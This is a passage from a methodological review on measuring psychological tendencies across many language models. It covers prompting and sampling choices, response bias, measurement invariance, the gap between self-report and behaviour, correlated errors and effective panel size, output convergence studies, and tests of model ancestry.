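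Consumer products often add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see. Researchers can avoid most of these by using the developer's programming interface and supplying one short system prompt of their own. Their results then describe the model rather than the product people use. The researchers' own instructions can also affect the results. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) told the models that there were no correct or incorrect answers. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) told them to act as a respondent, which might encourage a model to play the part of a person.

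The hosting provider can change even when the model's name does not. Contreras collected about 80% of DeepSeek R1's answers through DeepSeek's own service and 20% through Microsoft's Azure, which limited the rate of requests, and then merged the two sets. Keeping each model on one host avoids mixing answers from different hosts but can be much slower. Researchers who have to use two hosts can send the same few hundred questions to both and compare the answers before merging.

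Some providers fix the temperature or ignore the value a researcher requests. When one provider fixes it, the simplest remedy is to run the other models at the same value. A temperature of 1 is the most natural common setting, because each model then answers according to its own probabilities, but averaging out the randomness takes many runs. A temperature of 0 needs far fewer runs, but it replaces those probabilities with the model's single most likely answer. Suppose a model's probability of answering "true" ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of questions. At temperature 1, the averages over many runs have a variance of 1/12 between questions. At temperature 0, every answer becomes 0 or 1, and the variance triples to 1/4. *GYROval* cites a warning by Miller that gives the same two figures. It also cites a test in which 1,000 runs of an open-weight model at temperature 0 produced 80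 different texts. Special software can make the runs identical but reduces speed by about a third, and hosted services do not guarantee identical runs.

The reasoning a model writes before it answers usually counts towards its output limit. Contreras capped most models at 512 tokens but allowed four reasoning models 4,096, since the lower limit could have cut them off before they reached an answer. A study can run a hybrid model both with and without reasoning, although the reasoning runs cost much more. A study that forbids reasoning would have to drop any model that always reasons.

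Discarding refusals can distort a model's average, because a model that refuses the most sensitive items is then scored only on the milder ones. Many of the items used by Jung and colleagues concern race and gender, so they reduced refusals with instructions that tightly restricted the form of the answer. This gives more complete data, but it also suppresses behaviour that may differ between model families. Studies should therefore report the refusal rate for each model and condition as one of their results.

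Other replies contain no usable answer, and the rule for handling them can favour some models. Contreras's software looked first for a number in the requested format, then for the last valid number anywhere in the reply. It repeated failed requests until one succeeded, except where a provider's safety filter kept blocking them. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked the results. Repeating requests fills the gaps, but it records only the times a model complied. For the open models, Meyer and colleagues used software that restricts output to valid options, which guarantees an answer even when a model has not followed the question. Five of their 56 models gave the same number for every item of a 300-item questionnaire.

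A model's training data may also include the test. Lin notes that items from a standard personality inventory appear word for word on the web, so a model may reproduce learned associations with those sentences. Jung and colleagues reworded every item with GPT-5 and corrected the results by hand. They had 150 Americans answer both versions, because people also answer reworded items differently. Most models were about as consistent across the two versions as the people were, but Gemma 3 1B and 4B fell below the human range on the racism scale in every run. Rewording therefore requires a new human study, and it cannot remove what a model has learned about the test's purpose.

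### One protocol or one for each model

If every model gets the same prompt, any difference in the results must come from the models, but it may have nothing to do with the tendency under study. *GYROval* reports that on 1,000 questions with balanced answers, LLaMA-30B chose option A 34.6% of the time and option D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5-Turbo chose C most often, at 32.3%. If the biased answer is always option A, LLaMA-30B's tendency to choose A will inflate its measured bias. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found a preference for "A" in every model it tested, even when the researchers randomised which answer carried that letter. The standard remedy is to put every answer in every position in turn, which multiplies the number of runs by the number of options.

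Small changes in wording can also affect a model's answers. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested nine models on changes to survey questions, some known to influence people and others that should make no difference. No model showed all the human patterns, and all nine gave significantly different answers after some of the irrelevant changes. Using the same prompt for every model may therefore favor one family over another, since its wording is one arbitrary choice among many.

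Adapting the protocol to each model avoids some of these problems but gives the researcher more freedom to influence the result. CDEval, an earlier benchmark of cultural values, fits the weights of its prompt templates separately for each model. *GYROval* points out that two models' scores can therefore come from different mixtures of prompts.

The same danger arises when researchers develop a prompt on one model and then use it on all the others. Suppose that every model has the same average effect, and that the effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation of s. A researcher tries 20 wordings on GPT-5.4 and keeps the one with the largest effect. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 will be about 1.87s above the average. On another model, the same wording will be above average only to the extent that the two models respond to wordings alike. If r is the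 correlation between their responses, GPT-5.4 will appear to have the larger effect by about

1.87 s (1 − r)

With s = 0.2 and r = 0.3, the false difference is 0.26, which researchers could easily mistake for a family-specific finding. They can avoid this by developing prompts on models outside the panel, or by choosing several wordings in advance and treating variation between them as a source of uncertainty.

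A sensible compromise is to give every model the same scenario, question and options, since these carry the psychological content. Templates, output limits and answer formats can vary between models, as long as the changes follow a single written rule. If a change might also affect the content, researchers can run some of the models with and without it.

### Token probabilities or written answers

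There are two common ways to score a rating. Researchers can let the model write its answer many times and take the mean, or they can read the probabilities of the permitted answers and calculate the mean directly:

score = Σ k · pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of rating k after rescaling so that the permitted ratings add up to 1. A model that gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to the ratings 3, 4 and 5 has a score of 4.2. One reading can replace dozens of runs.

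For seven models whose probabilities were available, Contreras found a mean correlation of 0.999 between these scores and the averages of 30 written answers. The agreement is reassuring, although the correlation would be just as high if one method's scores were higher by a constant amount. The task also suited the comparison, because the models only had to fill in one number in a fixed format. In a freer format, most of the probability for the first token may go to words such as "I" or "Sure". If all the digits together have a probability of 2%, rescaling them still gives a precise score, but it is based on replies that the model would rarely give. Jung and colleagues chose written answers because earlier work had found them more reliable than first-token probabilities.

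The probabilities that this method needs are rarely available for hosted commercial models, so a panel of open and closed models usually has to use written answers throughout. If the open models were scored by probability and the closed ones by text, a difference between the two groups could come from the scoring method or from the models. Probabilities are still a useful check for the open models. Meyer and colleagues used both methods on their open models, and their main result on the reliability of tests held with both.

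### When equal scores mean different things

Even with a perfect protocol, a score of 3 from a Llama model may not mean the same as a score of 3 from a Qwen model. Psychologists face this problem when they compare countries or age groups. They ask whether a test has measurement invariance, that is, whether it measures the same thing in the same way in every group. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, set out the usual model for one item:

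X = α + λξ + ε

Here X is the answer, ξ (xi) is the true level of the trait, and ε is noise. The loading λ is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept α is the expected answer when the trait is zero.

Researchers test for invariance in three steps. They first check that the same items belong together in every group. If refusing requests and adding disclaimers go together in one family but not in another, a single "caution" score combines two separate behaviors in the second family. Next, they check whether the loadings are equal. As *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains, equal loadings allow researchers to compare relationships between variables across groups, but not averages. Comparing averages also requires equal intercepts, which researchers check last.

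For example, suppose ξ is how many of ten borderline requests a model declines, and models rate their agreement with "I decline requests that others might consider acceptable" from 1 to 5. The table gives the expected rating in family A and in two possible versions of family B.

| | Expected rating | Declines 4 of 10 | Declines 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 1 + 0.25ξ | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Family B, different intercept | 2 + 0.25ξ | 3.0 | 4.0 |
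| Family B, different loading | 1 + 0.125ξ | 1.5 | 2.0 |

If only the intercept differs between families, a model in family A that declines eight requests and a model in family B that declines four both have a rating of 3. If only the loading differs, a model in family A that declines four requests and a model in family B that declines eight both have a rating of 2.

Differences in intercept distort experiments less than questionnaires, because an experiment compares two conditions within the same model. Suppose an instruction raises refusals from four to eight in both families. The rating rises by 1.0 in family A and in the version of family B with a different intercept, because the intercept cancels out. It rises by only 0.5 in the version of B with a different loading, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the instruction works half as well there. A multi-model study of effects therefore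 needs equal loadings but can usually do without equal intercepts, as long as the manipulation does not change how the model uses the scale.

Sühr and colleagues argue that invariance between models "cannot be taken for granted", because developers tune them to different degrees on different data. Invariance is hard to test properly because the standard method estimates loadings and intercepts from many subjects in each group, and a family may have only three or four models. Repeated runs of the same model don't solve this, because they can't be treated as separate participants.

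### Fifty-six models and their response biases

Meyer and colleagues examined one way intercepts can differ. People and models may lean towards one end of a scale, or towards one labelled option, whatever the question. Questionnaires can reveal this if they include reverse-keyed items. For example, "I worry about things" counts towards neuroticism, while "I keep my cool" counts against it. A neurotic person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone who leans towards the "agree" end of the scale agrees with both.

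The researchers write respondent i's answer to item j as

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ (theta) is the trait, b is the response bias, and k is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reversed ones. Half the difference between a respondent's averages on the two sets of items gives the distance of the trait from the midpoint. The mean of the two averages, minus the midpoint, gives the bias. On a scale from 1 to 5, someone who averages 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that always answers 4 has a trait score of exactly 3 and a bias of 1.

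The study tested 10 closed models and 46 open ones with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using 29 instruments. Five were the scales of a 300-item personality questionnaire, for which the researchers had answers from 20,993 people. The other 24 measured attitudes to risk and included both questionnaires and behavioural tasks, such as choosing between gambles.

On the five personality scales, people with higher averages on the ordinary items had lower averages on the reversed ones, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82. Among the models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. The share of systematic variation due to response bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is this correlation. Response bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the systematic variation between models, compared with 9 to 16% between people. The team excluded no models and had not preregistered the study, but removing the five models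 that gave the same answer throughout left all the correlations positive, between 0.55 and 0.74.

These percentages apply only to the personality scales. For all 29 instruments, the researchers compared the share of reversed items with internal consistency, the degree to which answers to different items agree. Instruments with few or no reversed items looked very reliable, with an average correlation between items of 0.61, but the correlation was about zero on balanced instruments. Across instruments, the share of reversed items correlated with consistency at −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people. An instrument with few or no reversed items can therefore seem to measure a stable trait when it mostly measures a preference for high or low numbers.

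The percentages also describe differences between models, not the content of each answer. If similar post-training had made every assistant equally agreeable, the trait would not vary between them, and bias would account for all the systematic differences even though each model really was agreeable. In fact, most models scored close to the middle on the traits. The results also depend on which models are in the panel. Closed models had an average bias of 0.23 across the instruments with both kinds of item, about half the 0.48 for open models. Both exceed the human average of 0.09, but in that average, individuals who lean in opposite directions cancel out. On two of the five personality traits, the closed models were no more biased than the median individual.

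This bias ran towards both agreement and disagreement, so researchers cannot correct it by assuming that models tend to agree. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that in English, models leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. Balanced items work better because the bias cancels out of the final score. In tasks with gambles, the risky choice should be option A half the time. However, a reversed item may not measure quite the same thing as its counterpart, which is also a problem when testing people.

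Response bias could also affect the planned follow-up on gains and losses. If a model's ratings on a scale from −50 to +50 are b points too high, gains will appear b points more intense and losses b points less intense. A gain will then appear 2b points more intense than an equally intense loss. The team could check this by reversing the scale for half of the trials, so that −50 means very good. Meyer and colleagues suggest a similar change for questionnaires but have not tested it.

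### Do answers about behaviour match behaviour?

Sühr and colleagues compare giving a language model a personality test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of 0 would not mean the robot is dead. They argue that researchers should stop reading models' scores on human tests as human traits and should build tests for AI systems instead. Contreras built such a test, which makes that study a useful check on their proposal.

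The instrument began with 12 tendencies that earlier research had found to vary between models, such as flattery, hedging and refusing harmless requests. For each tendency, Contreras wrote 20 statements, roughly half of them reversed, and five scenarios with four possible responses. One statement reads "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The models rated statements from 1 to 5 and also completed a standard 44-item personality questionnaire. Each model received every item 30 times at temperature 1, each time in a new conversation. This produced 258,097 responses across all models.

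The 25 models came from 17 developers in five countries. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek made 12 of the models, and the other 13 developers made one each. The set included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as well as smaller open models such as Microsoft's Phi 4.

Contreras preregistered the study before collecting any data. The plan excluded a model if it refused more than 40% of the items, if its answers did not vary on more than 60% of them, or if the researcher lost access to it during the study. Fixing these rules in advance prevents a researcher from dropping a model because its results are inconvenient. No model met any of the criteria for exclusion, and the highest refusal rate was below 0.1%. The rule about variation makes sense only at a temperature well above zero, and even then it could exclude a model for giving the same answer to an item with very high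 probability.

A factor analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together across models, produced five factors based on 100 of the 240 statements. Contreras named them responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The preregistered method for choosing the number of factors had suggested 19, but many of those seemed to reflect the wording of the items, so Contreras chose five after comparing several solutions. The same factors appeared in the first 15 runs and the last 15, which shows that the runs were consistent, but both halves came from the same 25 models. In a harder test that left out one developer's models at a time, the factors mostly stayed the same, except that verbosity changed markedly without OpenAI's four models.

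To compare these self-descriptions with behaviour, Contreras gave each model 20 everyday requests, five times each, and collected 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300, and three AI models each rated all the replies except those from their own developer's models. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI ratings | Human and AI ratings |
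|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The average correlation between the models' self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the human ratings can explain only part of the low correlation, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations between 0.55 and 0.78. People and AI raters agreed fairly well about which models were guarded, but the models' descriptions of themselves did not match these ratings. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it far above average.

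Verbosity came closest to matching, but even there the interval included zero, and models that called themselves wordy did not write noticeably longer replies. For responsiveness, self-reports had a correlation of 0.53 with AI ratings but barely matched human ratings, so a researcher who used only AI ratings might have missed the discrepancy. The difference between the two correlations was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

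The study gives good evidence against a strong general link between self-report and behaviour, but weaker evidence about any single factor. With 25 models, the interval for the responsiveness correlation runs from −0.21 to 0.46, and Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The gap between self-report and behaviour may also come partly from the rating format, because statements and scenarios about the same tendency ranked the models in unrelated orders. That mismatch would make a ratings questionnaire a poor guide to conversation even if models could describe themselves accurately in some other way.

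Jung and colleagues found a similar gap with human questionnaires. Scores on the different tests were related roughly as they are in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (rank correlation 0.47), although with 17 models this is at the edge of what chance could produce. But the scores did not predict behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but wrote reference letters that described women as warm and generous. For both sexism and racism, models with lower scores tended to show more bias in practice.

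The two studies suggest that replacing human traits with ones designed for AI is not enough, because the new test also has to predict what models do. Contreras's test had excellent internal consistency but mostly failed to predict their behavior.

### Is strict invariance too much to ask?

Even human surveys often fail the equal-intercepts step. *An assessment tool for the international healthy eating report card* used two scales about young children's eating in Australia, Hong Kong, Singapore and the United States. Both scales had the same structure and loadings in all four places, but their intercepts differed between places. Requiring full invariance before comparing groups would rule out much cross-cultural research.

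Some researchers think that demanding measurement invariance is misguided. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, attribute much of the apparent failure of invariance to the fixed ends of scales. When a group's average is close to the top of a scale, its answers have little room to vary, and this changes the correlations between items even if everyone understands the items the same way. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong.

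*Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) takes a middle position, based on measures of trust from 546,954 people in 39 countries. Simple country averages were almost indistinguishable from scores that allowed for differences in loadings and intercepts. Bratt concludes that averages can be good enough for describing groups, although they may make the results look more certain than they are. Passing an invariance test also does not prove that a measure is valid, and critics of strict testing put more weight on whether a score predicts other things.

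This more relaxed view applies less well to language models. Part of the case for country averages is that errors in individual answers cancel out over thousands of people. A model's tendency to choose high numbers is the same on every run, so averaging a thousand runs does not remove it, and different biases are unlikely to cancel across a family of only four models. The critics prefer to test questionnaires by prediction, but the questionnaires in both Contreras's study and Jung's mostly failed that test. Full invariance may be too strict a condition for comparing model families, but comparing their average scores requires at least balanced items and evidence that the scores track behaviour in each family.

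## How independent are the models in a panel?

Even under a fair protocol, an effect that appears in twenty models counts as fewer than twenty independent confirmations. When models are closely related, their agreement is weak evidence that other models will behave the same way. Agreement would be much stronger evidence if the models were unrelated, but truly unrelated models are hard to find.

### Why models resemble one another

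The most closely related models share weights. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. This is consistent with Meta having built the vision model on a closely related text-only model.

Models with separate weights may still have learned from the same text, often from versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Some have also learned from another model's output, as when DeepSeek trained its chat model V3-0324 partly on R1's reasoning. Similar post-training also makes models more alike, since human raters at different companies probably reward much the same kind of answer. Several of these causes usually apply at once, so a resemblance between two models is not enough to identify which cause produced it.

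### The effective number of models

The design effect applies to related models as well as to repeated answers from one model. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. For a panel of k models with an average correlation of r between pairs, the effective number of models is

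n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average of k models whose results have a pairwise correlation of r is as precise as the average of k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent models. With k = 20 and r = 0.5, that is 20 / 10.5, or 1.9 independent models. Adding another 80 models with the same correlation raises the number only to 1.98, and no panel with that correlation can exceed 1/r, or 2. The denominator, 10.5, is the design effect, and confidence intervals widen with its square root. An analysis that treated the 20 models as independent would therefore report an interval less than a third of the correct width.

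*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula for yes-or-no votes, and the same steps work for other scores. The variance of an average is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by k². If every model has variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, this comes to

σ²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

and setting it equal to σ²/n_eff gives the formula. The derivation assumes that all models are equally variable and all pairs equally correlated. For a plain average, the second assumption does little harm, because only the mean correlation enters the sum. It matters more when a researcher is deciding which models to add.

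For example, suppose models correlate at 0.8 within a family and at 0.2 between families. Five models from one family are then worth 1.2 independent models, and five from five different families are worth 2.8. Twenty models in four families of five are also worth 2.8, so they provide no more independent evidence than the five models from different families.

Models from different families can still make many of the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent models. A second method, which does not assume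 equal correlations, gave 2.16. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent.

Some items are harder than others, which would lead even unrelated judges to make errors on the same items. To account for this, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation between models' errors fell to 0.060, so difficulty for humans explains little of the original correlation. Simulated panels of ten human labels per item had an effective size of 4.0 to 5.8 across three datasets, about twice that of the model panels.

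Choosing models from different families helped little. Pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most similar pairs were all from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the closest at 0.60. The panel had only two same-family pairs, so this is weak evidence about families in general. However, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found no detectable difference between same-family and different-family pairs among 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. Their average errors on each item correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures that limit the influence of extreme items. At 0.65, the 15 models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent models.

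A measure of independence should correlate the models' errors, not their answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five models provided the equivalent of 1.6 independent evaluations, with a correlation of about 0.52. But its calculation compares the models' votes with those expected if every package had the same chance of a "yes". Five perfectly accurate models would also vote together, and this method would count that agreement as dependence.

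### Shared mistakes among hundreds of models

Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer, using only questions that both got wrong. They took existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. They used a regression to estimate how much a shared developer, a shared architecture and greater accuracy each added to the agreement.

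| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| Average agreement when both were wrong | 0.423 | 0.60 |
| Extra agreement for same company | 0.066 | 0.022 |
| Extra agreement for same architecture | 0.076 | not available |
| Extra agreement if both models are one standard deviation above average in accuracy | 0.050 | 0.135 |

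On Hugging Face, two models with the same developer and architecture agreed about 14 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs that shared neither. On Helm, accuracy mattered far more to agreement than a common developer did. Choosing the best model from each company is therefore not a reliable way to get independent models. Kohli also found that keeping only the most accurate model in each of the seven families lowered the effective number of independent models from 2.18 to 1.93.

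Two problems complicate the comparison with chance. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would also agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing predicts, and Kim and colleagues have no human data for these questions. Leaderboards also contain some faulty answer keys. If two accurate models both gave the correct answer to a question with a faulty key, they would be counted as sharing an error, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors.

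The regression leaves much of the variation unexplained, and company names can be a poor guide to whether models are independent. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were directly related. A researcher who picked both for a panel would have listed them as different families.

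### The dispute over convergence in open-ended writing

Preferences and other psychological tendencies usually have no correct answer, so studies of leaderboard errors provide limited evidence about them. Researchers have also looked for convergence in open-ended writing, where many answers are equally good. They usually convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate the cosine similarity of two embeddings. A value of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and unrelated texts score close to 0.

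*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used this method to argue that language models produce strikingly similar text. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the paper reported that these formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objected to the paper's baseline, which was the similarity between answers to different prompts, typically only 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same question will easily exceed that, whoever writes them.

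Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a harder test, using pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, the original paper's threshold for convergence. The original paper reported 61.2%, which is still two to three times as high. However, a later multilingual study describes the original figures as coming from pairs of answers by the same model. If that is right, the remaining difference is mostly evidence that models repeat themselves, and little evidence of how similar different models are.

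The original paper's evidence on different models is harder to interpret. Of 1,250 answers to a prompt, the 50 most similar typically came from about eight of the 25 models. That number would be one if the models were completely separate and about 22 if they were completely interchangeable. Nobody knows what it would be for 25 human writers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

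They accept that the metaphors are concentrated. They had a model label 2,150 of the original answers, which came from 43 open models, and 90.2% used a river metaphor. Only 3.3% used weaving, so the answers had one dominant idea and many rare alternatives, with no second cluster.

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared how similar models' answers are with how similar people's answers are. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages from a public collection, each answered by at least three volunteers, and generated 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 open models in five families. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from two different models and 0.657 for answers from two different people. Using a different model therefore adds some variety, but less than asking a different person.

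The models were more alike than the people in every one of the 13 languages except Basque. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than the human average, and the other eight all involved very small models that often wrote incoherently outside English. As with the leaderboards, greater ability went with less variety, because the gap in variety between one model's repeated answers and the human answers was larger in languages that the model translated into more accurately.

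The comparison with humans is better evidence than a comparison with unrelated prompts, but the models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. Davey and colleagues checked the effects of length and choice of embedding only for repeated answers from one model. The comparison between models uses only one embedding method, and some of the gap may reflect the long, orderly style that assistants share.

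### The One-Word Census

One-word answers avoid most of these difficulties, because two words either match or do not. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty developers for one-word answers to 96 prompts, such as naming a tree, a tool or a cheese, or the unrestricted "Pick a word". Parikh planned eight runs of each prompt on each model, each in a new conversation with no system prompt, and obtained 78,348 usable answers.

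In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses. Oak accounted for 95% of the trees and hammer for 95% of the tools. When the models could pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The 87 models from major laboratories gave slightly more concentrated answers than the whole panel, so small models were not responsible for the agreement. Models that avoided the most common answer also tended to agree on the second. Of the inventors named other than Edison, 95% were Tesla.

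Twenty of the categories also appear in published data on people's first responses. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them, and the top answer had an average share of 69% for models and 36% for people. The people were American undergraduates from around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could, so their task differed from the models'. Pooling eight runs per model could also distort the comparison, so Parikh gave each model one vote in the 14 categories with full human data. The difference remained, at 75% for models and 34% for people.

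To measure how far each model departs from the rest, Parikh used the surprisal of its answers:

s = −log₂[(c + 1) / (N + V)]

Here c is the number of times the other models gave the same answer, N is the total number of answers they gave, and V is the number of different answers in the category. Suppose the other 104 models give 832 answers, 790 of them "oak", and there are 20 different answers in the category. "Oak" then scores 0.1 bits, and a tree that no other model named scores 9.7 bits. Each extra bit means the answer is half as likely among the other models. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers.

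Scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. The most conventional models were mostly heavily post-trained assistants from the major laboratories. Scores also depend on how a provider runs a model. For 25 hybrid models, the average score was 1.54 with default settings and 2.10 without reasoning.

Models from the same family resembled each other mostly in their rare answers. Parikh tested all 5,460 pairs of models for shared rare answers, allowing for how often each model avoids the common answer and how rare its other answers tend to be. No single pair stood out, but 96 categories are too few to detect much in one pair. Pooling the pairs by family showed a clear resemblance. For 56 of the 93 models with a relative (another model from the same family) in the panel, the model with the most similar uncommon answers was a relative. Chance would produce about 43 if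 relatives shared only a general tendency to give uncommon answers.

These family resemblances hardly affect the overall scores. When Parikh scored each model against only models from other families, the new ranking correlated at 0.993 with the original. The largest shifts were in the GPT family, which had 16 models in the panel. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, moved from 25th most unusual to 17th. The ranking is stable because most of the agreement is between models from different families, so the common answers stay the same when one family is removed.

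Parikh also tested whether models become more conventional over time, following releases within six lineages because the newer models as a whole may include more from conventional families. Surprisal fell with release order (correlation −0.27, p = 0.042), but developers release large and small models in different orders. When Parikh compared only models of similar size, the correlation shrank to −0.12 and was no longer significant. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conventional, whereas several of the fifth-generation Claude models became less so. DeepSeek showed no steady trend. V3-0324 scored 1.61 and its descendant V3.2 scored 3.23, so a model can differ greatly from one it descends from.

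The census is strong evidence that models share default answers. But models with the same default answer can respond differently to a change in the prompt, so they may not share psychological effects. An effective number of models calculated from one task may be badly wrong for another.

### How to infer ancestry

Researchers can sometimes work out what a model was built from even if its developers don't disclose it. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents statistical tests that compare models' weights. Each layer of a network contains thousands of hidden units, small computing elements whose order is arbitrary, so shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change the model's output. If two models start from separate random weights, similar units should be in the same positions only by chance, whereas tuning a model leaves its units where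 they were. One test matches each unit in one model to the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether matched units tend to occupy the same positions.

Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to 21 models with the same architecture (210 pairs). The tests identified all 69 related pairs, including one in which a developer had trained a descendant of Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens. A second version of the tests works across architectures and can trace individual layers. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to create the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

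Here, two models count as independent if they began from separate random weights, even if they learned from identical text or one learned from the other's answers. In one check, the researchers trained two models on the same data from different starting points, and the tests correctly treated them as independent. The Pythia versions that Trott compared would also count as independent, for the same reason. The tests can show that two models in a panel share weights, but not that they are independent in the sense a replication needs.

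For closed models, researchers have to rely on outputs. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method that geneticists use to reconstruct family trees. They treated the beginning of a text as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene. For two models with continuation probabilities P₁ and P₂, the similarity is

S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² · Σ P₂²)

where the sums run over all the texts and continuations. Identical models have a similarity of 1, and −log S gives a distance from which a standard algorithm can draw a tree. The method needs only 128 unfinished texts and 32 samples of each. Yax and colleagues used it on 111 open and 45 closed models, and it recovered most of the known families. On five descendants of Mistral 7B whose history was public, it reproduced the true tree exactly.

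The tree also grouped some models that share no weights. Meta's OPT, EleutherAI's Pythia and a model from the Falcon series appeared close together, which Yax and colleagues link to their training on versions of Common Crawl. The tree can therefore mislead as a record of descent, but it is still useful for judging a panel, because shared training text can produce shared behaviour just as shared weights can.

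Separately trained models can resemble each other more than a model resembles its own tuned version. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used another method to measure output similarity to Pythia-1.4B. A tuned version of Pythia-1.4B scored 0.771, while a Pythia model of the same size, trained separately on nearly the same text, scored 0.798. Zhu and colleagues found that the predictions of Llama 2 and CodeLlama, which Meta tuned from it, differed more than those of two independently trained models.

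Kuditipudi and colleagues propose a more reliable test of whether one model descends from another, and it does not need the weights. Models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. If a developer shuffled the training text, only a descendant's memorization should follow that order. The test gave very strong evidence of descent for all but six of more than 40 tuned Pythia and OLMo models. It also suggested that a published Pythia model is mislabeled, because its memorization followed the order of a different dataset. But the test requires the parent's training order, which few developers publish.

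### When every family agrees

Using only one model from each family keeps the most obviously related models out of the same panel, and a statistical analysis with family terms can account for the resemblance that remains within families. Neither method corrects for a cause that all the families share. If the same web pages give every model the same bias, that bias becomes part of the overall average and the variation between families may be close to zero, so the result looks like an especially successful replication.

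Kohli could separate models' correct answers from their shared mistakes because test questions have an answer key. Psychological experiments usually don't have one, and when ten model families show the same effect, the results alone can't show whether it is a property of language models in general or of the text they were all trained on. For example, if Marks and Vollberg are right that the asymmetry between gains and losses comes from the positive skew of human language, ten more families trained on ordinary text would probably show it too, but a model trained on more negative text might not.

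The census contains some evidence of a common cause of this kind. Parikh compared the probabilities that open base models gave to about six popular answers in each category. The models gave the panel's favourite the highest probability in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. The preference for oak therefore probably comes at least partly from the training text. Word frequency alone cannot explain such preferences, since the panel's favourite was the answer with the highest word frequency in only 14 of the 96 categories.

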